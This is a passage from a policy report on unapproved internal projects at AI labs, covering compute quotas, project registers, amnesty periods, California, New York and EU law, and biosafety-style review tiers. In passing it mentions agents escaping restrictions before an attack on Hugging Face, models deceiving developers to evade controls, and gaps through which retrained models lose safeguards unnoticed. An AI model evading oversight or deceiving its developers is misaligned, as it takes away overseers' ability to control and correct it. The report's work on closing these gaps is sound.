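A lab can give each technical employee an open quota of 500 GPU-hours a month for unapproved projects. That quota is enough for about 12 average jobs on Meta's research clusters and costs $750 to $1,500 at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. If 1,000 people used their full quotas, they would take up about 0.7% of the capacity of a lab with 100,000 chips. The closest precedent is DeepSeek's open cluster, though the only source for it is the company's founder.

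Before using the quota, the employee fills in a form that takes about three minutes and immediately receives a project number to put in their job scripts. Nobody has to approve the entry unless an answer shows that the project needs a review before it starts. The case for a short form rests on the survey at Ford, where some employees hid projects because they didn't want to spend time getting permission. Completed forms for the three invented projects might look like this:

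| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Suggest fixes for code | Make an internal model better at long debugging tasks | Let agents test changes to a training method overnight |
| Does it change a model's weights? | No | Yes | Yes, in small test models |
| Can agents start jobs? | No | No | Yes |
| Compute | No jobs, only requests to an existing model | 61,440 GPU-hours | Up to 640 GPU-hours a night |
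| Who will use the result? | The engineer and two teammates | The researcher, then perhaps colleagues | The team, if a change works |
| Expiry date | In a year | In 90 days | In 30 days |

The process ends here for Project A. It took the engineer three minutes, and the lab now knows why three accounts keep sending the same kind of request to an internal model.

Project C soon exceeds the open quota of 500 GPU-hours. If its agents submit forty jobs a night and each job uses eight GPUs for just under two hours, they reach the quota after about 31 jobs. The experiment stops overnight and the owner has to ask for more compute, so somebody else learns about the agents on the first day, even if the owner's form was vague.

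Project B would need 123 months of one person's quota. The researcher could use the first month for a trial at 0.8% of the full size and include the results in a request for the rest. But the quota would not stop a smaller project of the same kind. The 210 GPU-hours that changed the values of Thomson Reuters' model would fit easily into one month's quota, so for Project B, the answer about weights matters more than the amount of compute.

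Each entry also has a named contact, an experienced colleague outside the owner's chain of command. The contact helps the researcher in Project B find the right safety tests, and can point out that another team is already training a debugging model. Similarly, at HCL, a supervisor had three days to help the employee clarify an idea and estimate its costs before a panel of executives judged it. The experiment doesn't show how much this helped, because both groups of teams went through this stage.

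When an owner wants more compute, the contact passes the request to whoever controls the spare capacity, and that person answers within ten working days, compared with the 20 days HCL's panels had. The lab could grant large requests in stages, like the milestones at LinkedIn, so that Project B gets a tenth of its compute first and the rest after its tests. The lab has to approve requests reasonably often, because researchers who expect a refusal will soon stop asking. When it refuses a request, it should leave the project's entry open so that the owner can continue within the quota.

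Some people will borrow their colleagues' quotas. A project that draws on twenty people's quotas is hard to hide, so the lab could allow this, provided that all the compute goes to one registered project.

Finally, the project number stops working on its expiry date unless the owner renews it with a sentence about what has happened since. If the project has produced a model, the owner chooses whether to delete it, keep it for a stated reason or hand it to someone else. Expiry dates have the least evidence behind them of these measures, but they are more useful when agents do the work, because agents may carry on after the owner has lost interest. If the owner of Project C moved to another team and forgot about the agents, they would run for at most 30 more days.

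### Declaring existing projects without penalty

A new register starts without the projects people are already hiding. To bring those in, the lab could announce a period of, say, six weeks in which anyone can declare an existing project without being punished for not having approval.

The best-known model is in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. These reports have been a valuable source of information about hazards. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation in another way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, so it is an imperfect model for AI labs, where some owners of side projects knew they lacked approval.

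Freedom from punishment may not be enough, because people also hide projects in order to keep them. Suppose an employee puts the cost of being punished for a hidden project at 10 and the cost of losing the project at 5, and sees a 30% chance of being caught. If the lab always shuts down the projects it catches, the expected cost of hiding is 0.3 × (10 + 5) = 4.5. The cost of declaring depends on what the lab does next:

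| Penalty after declaring | Chance that the lab ends the project | Expected cost of declaring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 6 | Hide |
| 0 | 100% | 5 | Hide |
| 0 | 20% | 1 | Declare |

Few people would do this calculation, but it shows why a lab that forgives everyone and then cancels their projects may still get few declarations. The lab should tell staff in advance that most projects can continue, perhaps after some tests. Better detection also helps because it makes hiding a project riskier.

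The promise needs clear limits. It could cover the missing approval and the compute the project used, but not sabotage, cryptocurrency mining, or copying a model out of the company. Managers should not be able to use a declaration in a performance review. Under these terms the researcher in Project B would face no penalty, but colleagues would have to stop using the model until someone had tested it. The researcher would also list every copy of the model, which could save investigators a lot of work later.

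If the lab repeats the offer every year, people may wait for the next one. The lab would avoid this by making the offer for a single period, then adopting a permanent rule that someone who comes forward about a missing approval always gets milder treatment than someone the lab catches. The rule would also help a safety researcher whose alarming finding came from an unapproved test.

### Would registration spoil the secrecy?

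Criscuolo and ter Wal argue that people feel freer when they work in secret because no manager is watching them. On this view, a register of side projects would reduce that freedom by bringing the work back under a manager's eye.

But a lab can know that a project exists without judging its merit. It needs to know which model the project uses, what it changes and where the results go, but the form can leave out expected benefits. Line managers and the people who decide on promotions would have no access to an entry until its owner chose to share it. The contact and the staff who investigate unexplained jobs would have access. At HCL, by contrast, senior executives could read the details of every idea, which is reasonable for a suggestion system but would scare off many bootleggers.

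Neptune offers some indirect support for separating the registration of ideas from their evaluation. Its staff bootlegged even though they had to register early ideas, and cut back only when the company judged those ideas more strictly. This suggests they were reacting more to the judging than to the registration. It also shows that requiring staff to register ideas doesn't by itself bring hidden work into the open, particularly when the same managers run the register and choose which ideas go ahead.

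Secrecy also seems to have played little part in the development of Meena and Claude Code, whose makers didn't hide them. Other researchers may have good ideas that they wouldn't show anyone at an early stage, but there is no way to tell from the public record.

A lab could let those researchers run small trials without describing them, so that they could find out in private if an idea was hopeless. Since small trials made up much of the bootlegging at one of Augsdörfer's companies, each employee could have a standing entry called "exploration" for the first 50 GPU-hours a month, as long as the work did not change an internal model's weights or let agents start jobs.

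The register works only if managers keep their promises to the employees who list projects in it. If a director searches it for GPUs to reclaim and cancels three projects, other employees will hear about it and write vague entries or none at all. The lab could log who opens each entry and let the entry's owner see the log. Some employees would still not trust the register, and the lab would have to use its job records to find their projects.

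## Which projects must be reviewed before they start?

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws requires a lab to get approval before an employee starts an internal project. California, New York and the European Union make labs assess serious risks, publish a safety framework and report certain incidents, but mostly let them decide which work needs review first. The American rules for genetic engineering go further by sorting experiments into tiers, and a lab could do the same for projects on company compute.

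### What California and New York require

Kwon and Casper compared these laws as they stood in January 2026, when California's SB 53 had just taken effect and New York was still amending its RAISE Act. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version matches Kwon and Casper's account on the points relevant to internal projects.

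Both laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A derived model's total therefore includes the compute used to train the original. If the original was a frontier model, Project B's model is one too, even though the project adds less than a thousandth of the threshold.

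Retraining could even bring a model under both laws by pushing it past 10²⁶ operations. If a model had been trained with 9.995 × 10²⁵ operations, Project B's extra 8.75 × 10²² would bring the total to about 1.0004 × 10²⁶. The lab would then have a frontier model that it had not counted as one.

Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the year before. The largest duty is to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without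 meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

Before a company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. But both laws define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so internal use does not require a report. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment either. That exclusion would probably have covered the contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models while a faulty setting switched off the biological weapons filters.

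Internal use triggers other duties. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively." Debugging by one researcher and four colleagues probably wouldn't count as extensive use.

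Every three months, the company must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the supervising office to agree to any other schedule. Project B's training takes ten days, so the researcher could train the model, share it and delete it between two summaries.

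### Which incidents count?

California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they conclude that one has happened, or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Both laws list four kinds:

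- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Project B is arguably an unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, but the lab would have to report it only if someone died or was injured. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable. Published accounts mention no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so the lab would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes.

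One argument for a narrow definition is that if labs had to report every unapproved modification to the state, officials would receive thousands of reports about harmless experiments and might miss the serious ones. But a lab could sensibly use a much wider definition for internal reports, since it can deal with a missing safety test long before anyone gets hurt.

### Who can report a hidden project safely?

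SB 53 gives its strongest whistleblower protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group, and a California Legislature analysis of the bill confirms that one change removed contractors. This part of the law would not have protected any of the outside contractors with unfiltered access to Anthropic's models if they had noticed the problem and reported it.

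A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the transparency rules. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it. The law does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it offers little help in disputes like the one between OpenAI and its three former researchers.

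Other employees can still use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, to report violations. Suppose an engineer borrows Project B's model and finds that it answers a dangerous question. The engineer's job is writing code, so they probably aren't a covered employee. To rely on the general law, they would need reason to think the company had broken a rule, and building an unapproved model does not necessarily break one.

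The researcher who trained the model would be in a more awkward position. If they were a covered employee and reported a catastrophic risk, the company could not punish them for the report, but it might say it was punishing them for the unapproved training. Once the researcher showed that the report had contributed to the punishment, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. That standard is demanding, but a lab that consistently applied a written rule against unapproved training could still meet it.

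The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general law. Under the EU's AI Act, the bloc's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the Act and protects contractors as well as employees.

### What European law adds

The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, later training by the same company is part of the original model's lifecycle, so the Commission would not consider Project B's result a new model. If another company did the retraining, it would take on a provider's duties only after using more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a third is about 380 times what Project B uses.

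The AI Act's coverage of internal use is less clear. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, including for its "own use". A recital (a non-binding explanatory passage) adds that a model built into such a system should count as being on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore think most internal models in operational use would fall under the Act. They argue that its exemption for systems built solely for scientific research should not extend to AI that speeds up commercial model development. These boundaries were untested when they wrote.

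Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and they must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained access to more tools. But they decide for themselves what is material, and they could judge each of many small changes immaterial. For a model that never leaves the company, regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the company's processes and reports of serious incidents. The detailed report on the model's abilities is due only when the company places the model on the market.

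| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Do later modifications count? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the same model if the same company makes them |
| Reports on internal use | Summaries every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | A general framework, with detailed reports only for models on the market |
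| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Certain safety staff, with the general law for others | General state law only | EU directive, including contractors |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for these companies. The duties start at $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that could receive one. The fines do not apply to the employee who ran the project.

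### A company can't report what it doesn't know about

All these duties depend on the company knowing which models it has. The American laws require a summary of any assessment of internal risk, but a company won't have assessed a model that only one researcher knows about. A lab could therefore send California an accurate summary of all its assessments that leaves out Project B's model, even though the model is in the lab's storage.

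The deadlines for reporting incidents have the same weakness. They start when the developer discovers an incident or learns certain facts, but neither law specifies whose knowledge counts. If one researcher sees a hidden model deceive the developer's monitors and tells nobody, the developer could argue it has discovered nothing. A court might disagree, since companies can know things only through their employees.

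Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators, who must establish that a company is covered before they can demand information about what it is doing, but often need that information to establish that it is covered. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years, but the statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, not its models. A lab's own compliance staff have a similar problem, because they can ask about a project's safety tests only once they have heard of the project.

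The law touches on Project B in one place, where it requires a company's framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", so a lab can't just describe its defences against hackers. But the researcher in Project B retrained a copy and left the original alone, so a lawyer could dispute whether that modified the protected weights. A careful lab would cover copies explicitly.

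Promising thorough testing carries a legal risk, though, because both American laws can penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A lab that promises to test every derived model breaks that promise when Project B goes ahead, but it might not if it had promised to test only "significant" models. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, especially if they doubt they can find every project.

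The rule against misleading statements also gives labs some reason to look for projects they don't know about. A company does not violate the rule if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A lab that wrongly tells the state it has tested all its internal models would have a better defence if it had kept a project register and searched its storage for unknown projects. This is a reading of the text, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

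Of the remedies Kwon and Casper discuss, an auditable log of system modifications would help most with hidden projects. They also suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as reaching sensitive infrastructure or operating with reduced safeguards, rather than on whether the company calls it research. These criteria would fit Projects B and C better than "extensive" use does, but the company would still have to notice those features and report them honestly.

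### Changes that may be coming

California is considering a much stricter system. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations on 18 November for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and state power to order emergency shutdowns. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations are not law, but two bills the governor had recently signed create a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors.

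Independent testing would cover a hidden project only if the testers could look for models the company had not shown them. For example, they could compare the company's list of models with its job records and storage, which might reveal a model missing from the list.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence while companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. The paper notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This approach makes sense when nobody yet knows which rules work, but it is weak for hidden projects because the company supplies most of the evidence and may not have it.

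The law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress could also override the state laws. Roll Call (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would, for three years, override state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. A document from Representative Lori Trahan's office listed the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois among those that would become federal. The split between development and use would be awkward for hidden projects, because training Project B's model is development, while a colleague debugging code with it is use.

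*Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office in July, describes a bill with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risks. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. The power to block a release would do little about a model that nobody plans to release. In November, California was still planning to strengthen SB 53 and complaining about the lack of meaningful federal oversight, so neither proposal had replaced the state's law by then.

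### What the companies promise

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the wording of these documents now has legal weight. The companies revise them often, so the date of each version matters.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced what AI could do, and updates to existing models that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. Project B might meet neither condition, because the serious change in its model is a loss of safeguards rather than a gain in capability. The second condition also depends on someone measuring the gain.

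Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 extended safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. This addresses one of the main worries about internal use, that an AI system could speed up the development of its successors. But the "large-scale" condition would exclude a model with five users, and probably Project C.

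The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Project B increases the compute by about 0.09% and takes ten days, so it would not trigger an assessment by itself. These triggers suited the steady improvement of official models but were much too coarse for a short project that removes safeguards.

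Anthropic has also changed how it deals with insiders. In May 2025 it narrowed its main security standard for powerful models, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it included a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Such records would be close to what a lab needs to find Project B. But a goal is weaker than a commitment, and the value of the records depends on whether they include undeclared work.

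In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic will, as a further experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more capable. This is the closest thing these companies have to a rule that delays the start of work. It would delay Project C if the project's agents were going to run on a new model, because testing changes to a training method is capabilities research.

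Fourteen days is enough time to run many tests and fix some access settings. But the rule depends on the purpose of the work, and a researcher given access for a safety evaluation could start capabilities research on the first day, much as Project B runs under another project's approval. Anthropic could close that gap by withholding the model from everyone who doesn't need it for testing. It would also have to decide whether a retrained version of an old model counts as new.

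### Supervising internal deployment

Stix and colleagues proposed a fuller system in April 2025. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most could cover internal deployment under some interpretations. They addressed their recommendations to companies because the report's scope was limited, not because they had concluded that companies were the best place to intervene.

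Under one proposal, companies would test advanced models for scheming before using them internally. They would also write a system card (a document describing a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) then, rather than waiting for a public release. An Internal Deployment Team would handle the technical monitoring and human review, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise the decisions. Selected staff and government agencies would see the safety information. Companies and governments would also prepare joint emergency plans in case the other measures failed.

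Stix and colleagues compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. For hidden projects, several of the holes line up because the board, the tests and the system card all begin when someone proposes to deploy a model, which the researcher in Project B never does. Restricted access, by contrast, works without the researcher's cooperation. If downloading the weights of an advanced model requires a second person's agreement, the researcher has to talk to someone before the training can start.

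The proposal covers only highly advanced systems and deals mainly with scheming and the build-up of unchecked power, so it was not meant for sorting everyday side projects. It does cite biology as one field AI companies could learn from.

### How American biologists sort their experiments

Since 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists had called for caution soon after they learned to make it, before anyone knew how dangerous it was. The guidelines apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money for any of it, including experiments that someone else pays for. An institution that breaks them can lose its funding.

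Each institution has a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection to it. The scientist in charge works out which tier an experiment belongs to. In simplified form, the 2024 version has these tiers:

| Tier | Example | Who must act, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Much routine gene copying in a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* | Nobody, unless the institution has its own rules |
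| Registered as it begins | Creating a new kind of genetically modified rodent that needs only basic containment | The scientist files a document at the start, and the committee reviews it afterwards |
| Local approval first | Modifying microbes that cause human disease, or growing more than 10 litres of a modified culture | The committee approves before the work starts |
| Local and national approval first | Making genes for extremely potent toxins, or giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it | The committee and NIH both approve before the work starts |

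The second tier is the most useful idea for an AI lab because the scientist doesn't have to wait, but the committee learns about the experiment the day it begins and can stop it or ask for changes.

The guidelines also normally require institutions to report significant violations and accidents to NIH within 30 days. Starting an experiment without the required approval can be a significant violation even if nobody gets ill. Under SB 53, by contrast, an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as an incident in itself only if it results in death or injury.

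NIH updated the guidelines in 2024, partly to cover gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. In 2025 it began a wider effort to modernise biosafety oversight, so the details may change again. The practice of matching the level of review to the danger has lasted for decades.

There is surprisingly little evidence that scientists follow the guidelines, and a reliable count of unregistered experiments is hard to find. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of institutions for the minutes of their biosafety committees. It reported that many committees rarely met or kept poor records. The group was looking for failures, but missing minutes are fairly easy to verify.

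In a more serious case, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from laboratory work in 2006, and the university did not report it to the federal government until 2007, after the Sunshine Project had requested records. The government suspended the university's research on the most dangerous microbes, and the university later paid $1 million. The case mainly involved rules for dangerous pathogens, which are stricter than the NIH guidelines. If an institution could fail to report an infection under those rules, smaller breaches of the NIH guidelines could easily go unreported.

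### Tiers for Projects A, B and C

An AI lab could sort projects into three tiers: those exempt from review, those that staff register at the start, and those that need approval before starting. Staff would answer four questions on a short registration form, and the project would go into the strictest tier required by any answer.

| | Exempt from review | Registered as it begins | Approval first |
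|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A model the person may already use, left unchanged | Retraining a small model from an approved list | Retraining one of the lab's most capable models |
| Safeguards | No change | Changes only to a listed small model | A possible change to any other model |
| Autonomy | A person decides on each action | Agents start jobs within a fixed quota, from a restricted account | Agents have a person's full permissions or can edit shared training code |
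| Outside access | None | None | Internet access, outside users, or weights leaving the lab's systems |

No lab has tested these proposed tiers. They leave out compute on purpose because a few hundred GPU-hours can be enough to change a model's values. The open quota already limits how much compute anyone can use without asking.

Project A is exempt because the engineer already has permission to use the model, leaves it unchanged and decides what to do with each suggestion. The script is still listed in the project register, but no reviewer has to read it. The project would lose its exemption if the script used an outside chatbot.

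Project B needs approval first because it retrains a capable model and might change its safeguards. The researcher doesn't know the answer to the second question, and under the table, "possible" is enough to require review. The reviewer needs to agree on which refusal tests the researcher will run before and after training, where the copies will be kept, and that nobody else will use the model until it has passed those tests. The reviewer doesn't have to judge whether a debugging model is worth having.

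The researcher could still start some work the same day. Biologists can do much of their routine work in weakened *E. coli* without a review, because the strain survives poorly outside the laboratory. An AI lab could likewise publish a list of small models that anyone may retrain after registering. If the researcher retrained one of these on the debugging examples and it began refusing less often, they would have found the problem before retraining the powerful model.

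Project C also needs approval as it stands, because its agents run with all their owner's permissions. The owner could move it down a tier by giving the agents a restricted account with no internet access, a fixed quota, and no way to edit the shared training code. The agents could then test ideas on small models overnight. A person would have to approve any change to the code the lab uses for other models.

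This gives the owner a practical reason to make the project safer, since a restricted account saves them a wait. It also makes the tiers easier to enforce, because the scheduler can refuse jobs from an agent not using a restricted account, and the storage system can withhold the weights of capable models until an approval is on file. Neither check depends on the owner's description of the project.

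### Where the comparison with biology fails

Biologists usually know a good deal about a microbe before they modify it, and the NIH guidelines already sort many microbes into risk groups. Nobody can classify Project B's model as confidently, because retraining can change it in ways its maker did not intend. An AI lab therefore needs to review a project again once it has results. A project that began in a low tier should move to a higher one if its model is much more capable than expected.

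AI projects can also move too fast for anyone to review each job. Many biosafety committees meet about once a month, and at forty jobs a night, Project C's agents could submit 1,200 between two meetings. Biosafety committees usually approve a plan that covers a series of experiments. A reviewer of AI projects could likewise approve what the agents may do, then let them submit jobs until something falls outside the plan.

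Physical containment has no exact equivalent either. A microbe can escape and multiply, but moving it normally means handling a sample. An employee with the right permissions can copy a model's weights from their desk, and the copy works as well as the original. Some models can also look for ways around their restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, so a restricted account is useful only if someone has tested whether an agent can get out of it.

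The biggest difference is who enforces the rules. NIH can withhold money from a university, and its guidelines require two outsiders on every committee. An AI lab that adopted these tiers would write the rules, choose the reviewers and decide whether to make exceptions for its own leaders. Outside members would help, but the lab would choose them too, and it could dissolve the committee if a competitor got ahead.
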